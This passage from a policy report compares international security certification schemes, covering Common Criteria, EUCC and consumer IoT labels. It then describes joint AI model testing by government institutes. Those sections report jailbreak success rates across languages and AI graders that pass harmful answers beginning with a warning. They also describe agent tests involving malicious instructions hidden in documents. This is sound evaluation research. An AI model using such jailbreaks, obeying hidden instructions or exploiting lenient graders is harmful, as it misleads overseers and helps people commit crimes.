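- evaluations against a collaborative protection profile, with requirements drawn from levels up to EAL4.

Governments, manufacturers and laboratories write collaborative profiles in groups called international technical communities. Each profile comes with a supporting document on how to test the product. According to Common Criteria, the members wanted results that were "comparable, reproducible and cost-effective", and hoped to make ordinary products more secure without raising prices or delaying releases. An EAL4 evaluation against a manufacturer's own security target depends heavily on the laboratory's judgement, which a foreign government has little way to assess. Results from a detailed common test are easier to compare. In exchange, the members gave up recognising some of the deeper examinations.

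A manufacturer can still pay for a deeper evaluation, but other members need not recognise the additional part. Each German certificate carries a logo and a short text showing whether and how the arrangement covers it, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a guide from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency.

About ten countries and ten to twenty manufacturers took part in each of the early communities. They published the first profiles in February 2015, for network devices, firewalls and full-drive encryption. Other groups took much longer. Officials had completed the basic requirements for dedicated security components, such as chips that protect keys, by April 2016, but the profile did not come out until September 2020. Revisions can be quicker. The network device profile went from version 2.0 to version 2.1 in about sixteen months. At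 either speed, an AI profile that described particular models would be out of date on publication, though one that described testing methods might last longer.

### How much a certificate is worth

A certificate can be accurate and still mislead a buyer. Janovsky and colleagues recall a study of a version of Windows that had reached EAL4. The evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, so it gave little assurance to anyone who connected the computer to the open internet.

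The same researchers compared 5,356 current and expired certificates with a public American database of software vulnerabilities. They found 362 certified products with at least one known vulnerability, about 7 per cent. The real share is probably higher, because their method could link only 684 certificates to a product in the database. Roughly 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The evaluators might have caught some of these, but others may have depended on attack methods that nobody knew at the time.

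They also tested whether products with higher assurance levels did better, using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to zero when two things are unrelated. The correlation between a product's level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02. The correlation between its level and the average severity of those vulnerabilities was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have less serious vulnerabilities. This is the best statistical evidence in favour of the system, but it does not prove that evaluation made the products safer, because manufacturers choose which products to submit at which level, and careful manufacturers may aim higher. The researchers left smart cards out of these comparisons because that industry seldom reports its flaws to the database.

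The worst known failure involved such cards. In 2017 researchers discovered that certain chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys, a flaw known as ROCA. Infineon had used its own unpublished method for making the keys. A German laboratory had approved the method, and the German authority had certified the chips. Estonia had put the chips in more than 750,000 identity cards. An Austrian organisation warned all EU members in June but named other products, and the Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with their cards.

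ROCA shows how recognition can spread a mistake, since one laboratory's misjudgement in Germany affected identity cards in another country. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped how certified products depend on one another and identified about a dozen components on which at least a tenth of all certified products rely. Many companies similarly build their AI products on a handful of models, so a mistake in evaluating one model could affect every product built on it.

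### Certifying a product that keeps changing

A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. Zorz (2026) points out in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that a certificate does not show whether the product is secure today. When the manufacturer of a certified router releases a security patch, the owner has to choose between installing it, and so running a version that the laboratory did not examine, and keeping the certified version with a weakness that attackers know about.

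Changes to a certified product are covered by a procedure called assurance continuity. If a change is minor, the manufacturer describes its effects in a report, and the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. After a major change, the laboratory has to examine the product again.

In practice the procedure has let some weaknesses through. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a vulnerability was found after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was first certified. In several updates, the problem was declared outside the scope of the evaluation, for reasons given in a report that the public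 cannot see.

Since June 2019, the arrangement has also removed old products from its main list by archiving their certificates after five years, though that is a long time in software.

The European Commission tried to distinguish minor from major changes more clearly in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025). Under the regulation, a change is major if it may weaken the assurance that the certificate expresses. Repairing an exploitable vulnerability is one example, so an urgent repair calls for a new evaluation. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. Manufacturers can avoid some of the delay by having evaluators assess their process for handling patches as part of the original certification, and then applying patches under that process.

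This last idea is the most useful one for AI. Developers change their models so often that fully evaluating every version would be impractical. Evaluators could instead examine how the developer tests each change, and return when a change is large. But large changes are harder to identify in an AI model than in a router's software. A programmer who alters one function of a router can usually list the parts that depend on it, while an AI developer often cannot predict how a little extra training will affect a model's behaviour elsewhere.

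### Europe builds its own scheme

European countries had long accepted higher-level certificates from one another than from the other members. Under the SOG-IS agreement, they typically recognised certificates up to EAL4, and higher ones for smart cards and for hardware in protected casings, such as payment terminals (CyberCercle, 2026). The European Commission has now turned this agreement among agencies into EU law as the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which has applied since 27 February 2025.

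| | Who takes part | What members recognise |
|---|---|---|
| CCRA, since the 2014 revision | 36 countries | EAL1 and EAL2, or up to EAL4 with a collaborative profile |
| SOG-IS | A group of European countries | Typically up to EAL4, and higher for smart cards and protected hardware |
| EUCC | EU member states | The scheme's two levels, "substantial" and "high" |

EUCC uses the same standard and much of the same paperwork. Its two levels depend on how thoroughly evaluators have searched for vulnerabilities, and manufacturers may not assess their own products. National schemes that covered the same products had to stop taking new applications in February 2025 and finish their remaining work within a year. France issued the first two certificates, according to *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France* (2025), a notice from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Private certification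 bodies may also issue certificates, and ENISA has reported one from such a body in Spain.

The new scheme makes recognition less certain for countries outside the EU. For the EU to recognise certificates they issue under EUCC's rules, they must conclude a mutual recognition agreement with it. The European Commission set demanding conditions, including an independent public authority that can investigate and impose penalties. For the "high" level, the two sides must also set up a joint system of peer assessment. The regulation's preamble states that such agreements should replace the existing ones, which member states may continue "for a limited period", but it gives no end date.

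In 2026 the two systems therefore run side by side. Seven of the CCRA's 18 issuers are EU members, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, whose schemes *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* identifies as the three most productive. An American or Japanese certificate still counts in Europe under the CCRA, but a European buyer that requires an EUCC certificate could reject it. If the limited period ended without new agreements, the CCRA would lose its largest issuers, or at least their commitment to accept certificates from outside Europe.

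The rules treat foreign governments differently from foreign companies. A manufacturer from any country can have its product evaluated in Europe, even if its government does not take part in the CCRA. China's government does not, but in July 2026 H3C, a Chinese maker of network equipment, announced that its wireless controllers and access points had received an EUCC certificate at the "substantial" level (H3C, 2026).

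## Security labels for consumer devices: from a British code to laws and linked labels

Few makers of baby monitors would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a Common Criteria evaluation. Governments that wanted safer cameras, toys and routers in homes started with a much shorter list of requirements. Britain published thirteen guidelines in October 2018. A European standards body issued a similar specification in February 2019 and a full standard in June 2020. British law has required versions of the first three guidelines since 2024. Singapore based a label on the European standard and has signed recognition agreements with five other countries.

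### Three requirements that are easy to check

In the 2016 Mirai attack, attackers took over home routers, cameras and similar devices and used them to cut off much of the internet on the US East Coast, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. (IoT, the Internet of Things, means everyday objects with an internet connection.) Many such devices left the factory with the same user name and password, often "admin" for both.

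The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) puts three guidelines first, on the ground that they would bring the largest security benefits in the short term:

- Every device has its own password, and a reset does not restore one that all units share.
- The manufacturer gives a public contact for reporting security flaws.
- The manufacturer provides software updates and publishes the minimum period for which they will continue.

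Most of this is easy to test. A tester can buy two cameras of the same model, compare their passwords, reset both and compare again. The contact and the update period should be on the manufacturer's website. Testers in different countries would nearly always reach the same answer. The sixth guideline, that manufacturers should limit the software to what the service needs, is harder to test because two competent testers could disagree about what the service needs.

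The three requirements were also easy to agree on because they cost little and few people would defend shared passwords. *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* (2018), a blog post written on behalf of the code's drafters, says that the code contains nothing "truly ground-breaking" and that many of the measures are not difficult.

Few questions in AI testing are this simple. An institute could easily check whether a developer publishes a contact for reporting flaws, or how long it promises to keep fixing a model, but it would not learn from either check whether the model can help someone break into a bank.

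### How the British text spread

When Britain published its code as national advice, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) was already working on a matching specification. Ahmadi (2023), in *EN 303 645 Ecosystem Update*, dates the start of that work to June 2018, four months earlier. ETSI released the specification in February 2019 and began turning it into a European standard the same month. It worked with Europe's other standards bodies, included the core of a German specification, and put the text to a public enquiry and a vote across Europe. The standard, EN 303 645, came out in June 2020.

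ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), the current edition of the standard, is free and only 41 pages long. Several countries, including Australia, have adopted an identical text as a national standard. Private companies also spread the standard, and ETSI has listed more than a dozen testing firms and certification programmes that use it or have mapped their own requirements to it.

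In Britain, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 provided the legal basis for the three requirements. The law requires less than the code on updates. Under the code, manufacturers should supply updates promptly, but the law only requires them to provide information about the minimum update period, according to the summary in the Singaporean agency's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025). A manufacturer that promises updates for only a short time could still comply.

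Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU, and before 2024 no British law obliged manufacturers to follow the guidelines. The guidelines still spread because they were short and free to copy, and because ETSI's involvement let other governments adopt a European standard instead of a British ministry's advice. A small market can therefore start a norm if its text has the same advantages. ETSI's role fits Mattli and Büthe's finding that early involvement in a standards body brings influence.

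It is harder to tell how much each of these conditions mattered. Mirai had given many governments the same worry, so a different text might have spread just as well. The other ten guidelines were just as free and went to the same standards body, but the British law included only the first three. Ease of checking probably decided which guidelines were included once officials needed rules they could enforce, although the government had also expected those three to do the most good.

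### Singapore's four levels

Singapore, a far smaller market than Britain, has a Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme that gives a device one to four asterisks. The manufacturer chooses a level, and the device must pass the checks for that level and every level below it. The table shows what each level requires and which foreign scheme Singapore has matched to it.

| Level | What the device or its maker must show | Matching scheme abroad |
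|---|---|---|
| 1 | The three basic requirements | Britain's law; Japan's one-star label |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of EN 303 645 | Germany's IT Security Label |
| 3 | Secure development, and a laboratory's automated scan of the software for known weaknesses and malware | Finland's label, until it ended in July 2025; South Korea's "Basic" certificate |
| 4 | A laboratory's simulated attacks on the device | None |

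The label is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need at least Level 1 to be sold for use in Singapore. The government will raise this minimum to Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to CAICT, a Chinese state research institute.

Singapore signed its first recognition agreement, with Finland, in 2021, followed by agreements with Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. The level Singapore assigns to a foreign label seems to depend on how much evidence the label requires. Germany's label relies on the manufacturer's own declaration, as BSI's *The IT Security Label for manufacturers* explains, and Singapore treats it as Level 2. South Korea requires a laboratory test for all three of its certificates (Lite, Basic and Standard), and Singapore treats Basic and above as Level 3. In return, Germany accepts Singaporean labels at Level 2 and above, and South Korea accepts those at Level 3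 and above as meeting its Basic requirements.

Under the agreement, a company with a Singaporean Level 3 label for a smart camera can get the Korean Basic certificate without paying for a second round of laboratory tests. A company with a German label saves less, because it still has to pay for the laboratory scan if it wants Level 3 in Singapore. The Singaporean agency's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* (2024) promises savings in cost and time but gives no figures.

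The early agreements did not cover most labelled products. Slides from ITU (2023), the UN's telecommunications agency, indicate that about 82 per cent of applications in Singapore were for Level 1, which neither Finland nor Germany recognised.

Two later agreements cover this lowest level. Since January 2026 Britain has treated any product with Singapore's voluntary label as complying with British law. A product that complies with the British law can get Singapore's Level 1 label through a simplified application. These agreements probably save more paperwork than testing, since the basic checks are cheap.

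National differences reappear in the agreement with Japan, in force since June 2026. Japan's one-star label has requirements beyond the three basic ones. A Singaporean label meets only part of the Japanese criteria, according to *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR* by IPA, the Japanese agency that handles applications. The manufacturer can skip the matching items on the Japanese checklist but must still complete the others.

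### Why separate agreements do not add up

A manufacturer cannot chain these agreements together. In an example from the agency's guide *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*, a company that used a Finnish label to get a Singaporean one may not then use the Singaporean label to apply for a German one. The rule makes sense, because Germany agreed to trust Singapore's checks and not those of every country that Singapore trusts. But it means that each pair of countries needs its own agreement, so eleven countries would need 55 agreements (11 × 10 ÷ 2).

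In October 2025, agencies from eleven countries held the first meeting of the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative. The members are Australia, Britain, Brunei, Canada, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In the *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025), the Singaporean agency argued that a framework for many countries would be more efficient than agreements between two. The members announced only an "intention to consider a common approach" to requirements and did not commit to accepting one another's labels.

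Singapore also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 27404, which provides a framework for designing labels for consumer devices. It could make new labels easier to compare, because their designers would start from similar levels and definitions, but it would not oblige any government to accept a foreign label.

### Labels and actual security

Singapore had labelled more than 500 products by October 2024 and more than 800 a year later. This is quick growth for a small country, but it partly reflects the law, since routers cannot be sold there without a label and made up 49 per cent of applications in the 2023 figures.

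These numbers measure participation. To find out whether devices became more secure, researchers could buy similar devices released before and after the British law took effect and count how many in each group have shared passwords. They would also need to compare the results with those from countries that have no such law, since manufacturers might have dropped shared passwords anyway. Even if newer devices were clearly more secure, millions of older ones would remain in people's homes.

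Germany may have some of the necessary evidence. BSI checks whether labelled products meet the requirements, picking some at random and others deliberately, according to its *Prepare for the Cyber Resilience Act with the IT Security Label*. The random checks could show how often manufacturers' declarations are true. As with Common Criteria, they could not show that the label caused any improvement, because manufacturers choose whether to apply for it.

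### The delayed American label

The United States is a far larger market than Britain or Singapore, but its label, the Cyber Trust Mark, was not yet on any products by early December 2026. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the FCC, the telecommunications regulator, set up the framework in March 2024. A private "lead administrator" was to develop the detailed standards and testing procedures, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

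The first lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, investigated its connections to China, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reported. In April 2026, the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance. In late October, Commissioner Olivia Trusty took charge of the rollout and set a goal of getting labels onto products in 2027.

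The FCC has asked for comments on the label's design, certificate renewal, checks on products already on sale and complaint handling, according to *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026). The security requirements and tests are also undecided. Other governments can hardly match their labels to the American one until they know what it requires.

The FCC refused to shield participants from lawsuits, so a company that displays the mark could face claims from customers if its device is hacked. Liability can help a standard spread, as it did with gas stoves, but here it may give manufacturers another reason not to join a voluntary scheme.

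### Compulsory rules in Europe

The EU is making security compulsory through its Cyber Resilience Act. Products with digital elements will have to comply with the act to be sold in the EU, as NCSC-FI's *Cyber Resilience Act, CRA* explains. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and their main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the Finnish law firm Dittmar & Indrenius.

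Such rules may make voluntary labels largely unnecessary. Finland ended its label on 31 July 2025. Separate EU security requirements for wireless devices took effect the next day, according to Traficom, the agency that had issued the label. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove that the new rules were the reason.

Germany has kept its label and is gradually aligning it with the Cyber Resilience Act, so that manufacturers can use it to prepare for the Act. But BSI warns that the label cannot guarantee compliance or create a legal presumption of it. Manufacturers will still have to do more on risk management, documentation and vulnerability handling.

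In 2021 ETSI described EN 303 645 as unsuitable to become a harmonised standard under the EU's rules for wireless devices, though it could inform the writing of one. Products that meet a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. So although EN 303 645 is a short text that helped Britain and Singapore reach agreement, it is not enough to satisfy European law.

A label can still be useful alongside a law if it shows how far a product exceeds the legal minimum. Singapore already does this with routers, for which Level 1 is compulsory and the higher levels are optional. Germany's label has only one level, so it becomes less useful once every product must meet the EU's requirements. If Germany ended its label, Singapore's agreements would no longer cover any label in the EU. Germany could not make up for this by exempting Singaporean manufacturers from the Cyber Resilience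 Act, because the Act is EU law.

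## Joint tests of AI models by ten governments' institutes, 2024 to 2025

Between October 2024 and July 2025, institutes from ten governments carried out three rounds of joint tests of AI models, mainly to find out why their results differed. Testers in different countries can easily agree on whether two cameras share a password, but they find it much harder to agree on how well an AI model does arithmetic or how often it helps someone commit a crime. The models tested are now long out of date, so the scores matter less than why they differed.

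### A network without powers

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a name it kept until December 2025. Its members are institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to NIST's launch fact sheet. The idea came from a statement that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy also signed it but are not among the members, and the last place in the Network went to Kenya, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the American think tank CSIS.

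In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) calls itself a "forum" for technical experts. Its members "plan to work towards building common best practices" for testing. They may also run joint tests and share the results of domestic tests, "as appropriate".

The Network has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a developer submit a model or delay a release. No member has to accept another's findings. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement agree that they "should recognise" one another's certificates, but the Network's mission statement contains no similar commitment. CSIS found that only one member, the EU's AI Office, had a regulatory role in its own jurisdiction.

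### November 2024: three scores for one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in the weeks before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 has questions about a text, including some that the text does not answer, to test whether the model makes things up. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages. The institutes knew GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but they wanted to study the testing itself.

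The table shows the scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The reading score, F1, is high when an answer contains the right words and few others.

| Institute | Maths (GSM8K), per cent correct | Reading (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | Prompt in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
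| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

In the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its text. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct.

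The American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team on the reading test because it deliberately spent extra time improving its instructions. The American score is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could get out of a model, since an attacker would also work on the prompt. The British score may better reflect what a casual user would get. The Network suggested reporting how scores vary across prompting strategies, which would have shown readers both.

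Only the United States ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The institutes concluded that native speakers should help with such tests. They also discussed writing down an experiment's plan before running it and agreeing in advance on how to report negative results.

### February 2025: the same questions in ten languages

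The second exercise, which Singapore led with Japan, tested whether models are as safe in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), which anyone can download. The full set of 699 prompts included requests for help with crimes, for private information and for ways around copyright, as well as attempts to make the model ignore its instructions (jailbreaking).

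The institutes translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some of these languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Another AI model then graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and speakers of each language at the institutes graded the answers again.

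Human graders found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and were weakest at resisting jailbreaking. In Japan's own tests, jailbreaking attempts against one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. A government that tested only in English would have badly underestimated this weakness.

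The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, humans rejected 81 as unacceptable, while the AI grader rejected only 41 of those 81. The model's share of acceptable answers was therefore about 80 per cent according to the humans and 90 per cent according to the AI grader. The AI grader often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

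In Kiswahili, the AI grader also rejected some answers that the Kenyan reviewers considered acceptable, so an institute could not fix the problem by subtracting ten points from every AI-graded score. The human reviewers of the Japanese answers could see the AI's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced them, so the real disagreement could be larger than reported.

Human grades are not fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed in several cases, and some changed their verdicts when they reread an answer. A French and an English reviewer also graded two similar answers about disabling copyright protection differently, because they disagreed on whether the steps were detailed enough to follow. The Korean team recommended a scale with several grades instead of only "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

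Small changes in translation and differences in local law altered what some prompts tested. In one English prompt, the user asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Canadian reviewers noticed that a request to get around the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a request to break the law in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Models also often answered in the wrong language. Japan found that 62 per cent of the answers in one Japanese test were in English, so the "Japanese" score was largely a score for English text.

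Britain led separate cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large. The tests used Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, and an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software before they started, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time afterwards. It also warns against treating the results as a judgement on whether any model is safe to release.

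### July 2025: agents that use tools

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use software tools, for example to search a mailbox or run a program. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the Network published the results alongside a meeting in Vancouver. Every member except the United States took part, although the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

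Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In one task, the agent had to post some tweets from a file, and one tweet contained a password. The tools only simulated their effects, so nothing was actually posted. Two models acted as agents, and two other models and human reviewers graded them. The AI verdicts were kept on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human reviewers.

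The agents behaved safely in about 46 and 23 per cent of tasks on average. The AI graders disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

The pass rate was hard to interpret. An agent passed if it refused a criminal request but failed if it refused an innocent one. It also passed if it did not follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document, whatever the reason. In Farsi, agents often seem to have passed this way because they could not use the translated tools. The Canadian team therefore expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. France recommended separate pass rates for each kind of task, which would make it easier to tell caution from incompetence.

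Even a single institute's score can depend on how tasks are counted. The Farsi appendix gives one agent's English pass rate as 57.1 per cent, and the French appendix gives it as 60 per cent. The two teams may have differed in how they treated tasks that reviewers could not judge. If the agent passed 89 of 156 tasks, its rate is 57.1 per cent, but if eight of the 156 could not be judged and a team left them out, the rate is 60.1 per cent.

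### Changing one setting at a time

Britain led the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, which looked most directly at why testers get different scores. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly released models, which they called E and F, on the 40 tasks in the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. In each task, the agent had to get past some kind of security to find a hidden piece of text.

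The testers started from common settings: ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and tools for running commands and Python programs. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7. They then changed one setting at a time.

| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent, while Model F was much less sensitive |
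| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt, with two more elaborate versions (all at a temperature of 1.0) | Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5 per cent to 62.0 and 62.8, but a statistical analysis of all the tests found no significant effect |
| Tools, removing either the command line or Python | A slight decline, because the models usually found a way around the loss |
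| Attempts, from one to ten | Scores became less uncertain up to about the fifth attempt, and then hardly at all |

The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference. With the original prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5 per cent of Intercode tasks but about 10.5 per cent of Cybench tasks. Saying that a model solves two thirds of hacking tasks therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks.

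Because the changes were small and the testers tried only two models, these results do not show that prompts, tools and token limits are generally unimportant. Temperature had a large effect on Model E, but South Korea found no significant effect when it varied temperature for another model in the fraud and leak tests. Seah and colleagues' detailed results show the decline for Model E, but their closing summary attributes it to Model F, so an institute that relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model's settings.

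Faults in the tests caused some of the models' failures. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. A more capable model might have worked around these faults, but they could still have made E and F look less dangerous than they were. The testers recommended checking that every task is solvable and considering whether to drop tasks that repeatedly fail because of faults.

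### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the institutes' roles in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Others translated, graded or wrote new tasks, and some ran tests of their own. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading guides. The records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any exercise.

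The records do not show whether these two institutes chose their roles. Sharing the work this way is efficient, and Canada's and Kenya's language skills improved the tests. But an institute that has not run a test itself may find it hard to check another's score. Reading the logs helps, as the maths test showed, if the readers know what to look for.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the whole Network as of October 2026, but smaller groups have continued joint testing. South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office and customer service tasks (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

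### How much of a gap is chance?

Two institutes can follow the same method perfectly and still get different scores. Suppose a model would answer 70 per cent of a very large pool of questions correctly, and two institutes each draw 200 questions from the pool at random. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true value by luck. Here it is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

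The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is √2 times that of either score, or about 4.6 points. In about 95 per cent of such pairs of tests, the gap will be smaller than 1.96 × 4.6 ≈ 9 points, so one institute could report 66 per cent and the other 74 without either making a mistake. To reduce that limit from 9 points to 3, each institute would need about 1,800 questions, nine times as many.

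Many of the joint tests were smaller than this example. The fraud and leak tests had 156 tasks per language, so a difference of 2 points is about three tasks. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers always report the number of samples and a confidence interval, the range in which the true score probably lies.

Using the same 200 questions takes less work than using 1,800. It also means the two institutes' results can't differ because they drew different questions, which leaves only the randomness in the model's answers. But if those 200 questions are unusually easy, both institutes will overrate the model and their agreement will be misleading.

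Repeating each question reduces the standard error only if the model's results vary between attempts. If the model always solves 140 of the 200 questions and never solves the other 60, ten attempts give no more information than one, and the standard error stays at 3.2 points. If it instead has a 70 per cent chance on every question at every attempt, ten attempts reduce the standard error to about 1 point. Real benchmarks are somewhere in between. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so its score would also depend on whether a single success is enough to count a task as solved.

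Chance cannot explain Singapore's original maths score, because the 6.5-point gap was many times the American margin of error of 0.5 points. But if each institute had used its own set of 200 questions, a software error that lowered a score by 5 points could easily have been mistaken for chance variation.

### What a standard would have to fix

A government that wants to rely on another's score needs to know that its own institute would have got roughly the same one. The three exercises suggest that a standard would have to specify at least the following:

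- the exact version of the model and the system it runs on;
- the questions or tasks, or a rule for drawing them and a minimum number, with approved translations for each language;
- the number of attempts, and whether a task counts as solved after one success;
- what counts as a pass for each kind of task, and what to do with answers that nobody can judge;
- how the software extracts the answer, who grades it, and how many answers human reviewers must check in each language;
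- a check that every task is solvable with the tools provided;
- a confidence interval with every score.

The best prompts, temperature and token limits vary from model to model, so a standard that fixed them for everyone would make some models look weaker than they are. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few representative tasks before the full test. A standard could prescribe these trials, specify how much effort to put into them, and require testers to report the settings they chose. It would also need to state the purpose of the test, because testing for the worst a model can do takes more work on the prompts than testing ordinary use.

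The institutes would also have to share their code and logs with each other, because that is how they found the errors in the maths test. Sharing was easy with a public benchmark and a downloadable model, but it is much harder when the questions are secret or the model is unreleased.

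## The written guidance of 2026: what the ten governments could agree on

In December 2025 CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They dropped "safety" from the group's name, made Britain its coordinator and discussed good testing practice. They published a list of principles in February 2026 and their first joint guide, which covers one kind of test, in July. The guide tells testers to record and justify their choices but leaves most of those choices to them.

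### Why "safety" went

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. It also stresses public trust, which the government considers vital to AI adoption.

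Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the Network's renaming as part of a trend. AISI and CAISI had both removed "safety" from their own names earlier that year. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a new mandate as well as a new name. In 2024 the Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had described its members as organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) instead lists CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

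The work changed less than the name, since the joint exercises had been about measurement from the start. The Singaporean and Canadian institutes still call themselves AI safety institutes. But the July guide does show the new emphasis. The members justify it mainly on the grounds that businesses and governments need to work out how best to adopt AI.

### Eight principles and five open questions

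UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the February agreement. According to its eight points, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- describe their methods openly enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose settings that fit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary one;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
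- report each evaluation separately;
- explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists understand;
- state how uncertain the results are, and make test conditions realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Like the British guidelines for household devices, the list gained support partly because it is largely uncontroversial. But compliance is harder to check than with the British guidelines, because words such as "realistic" leave a lot to the tester's judgement.

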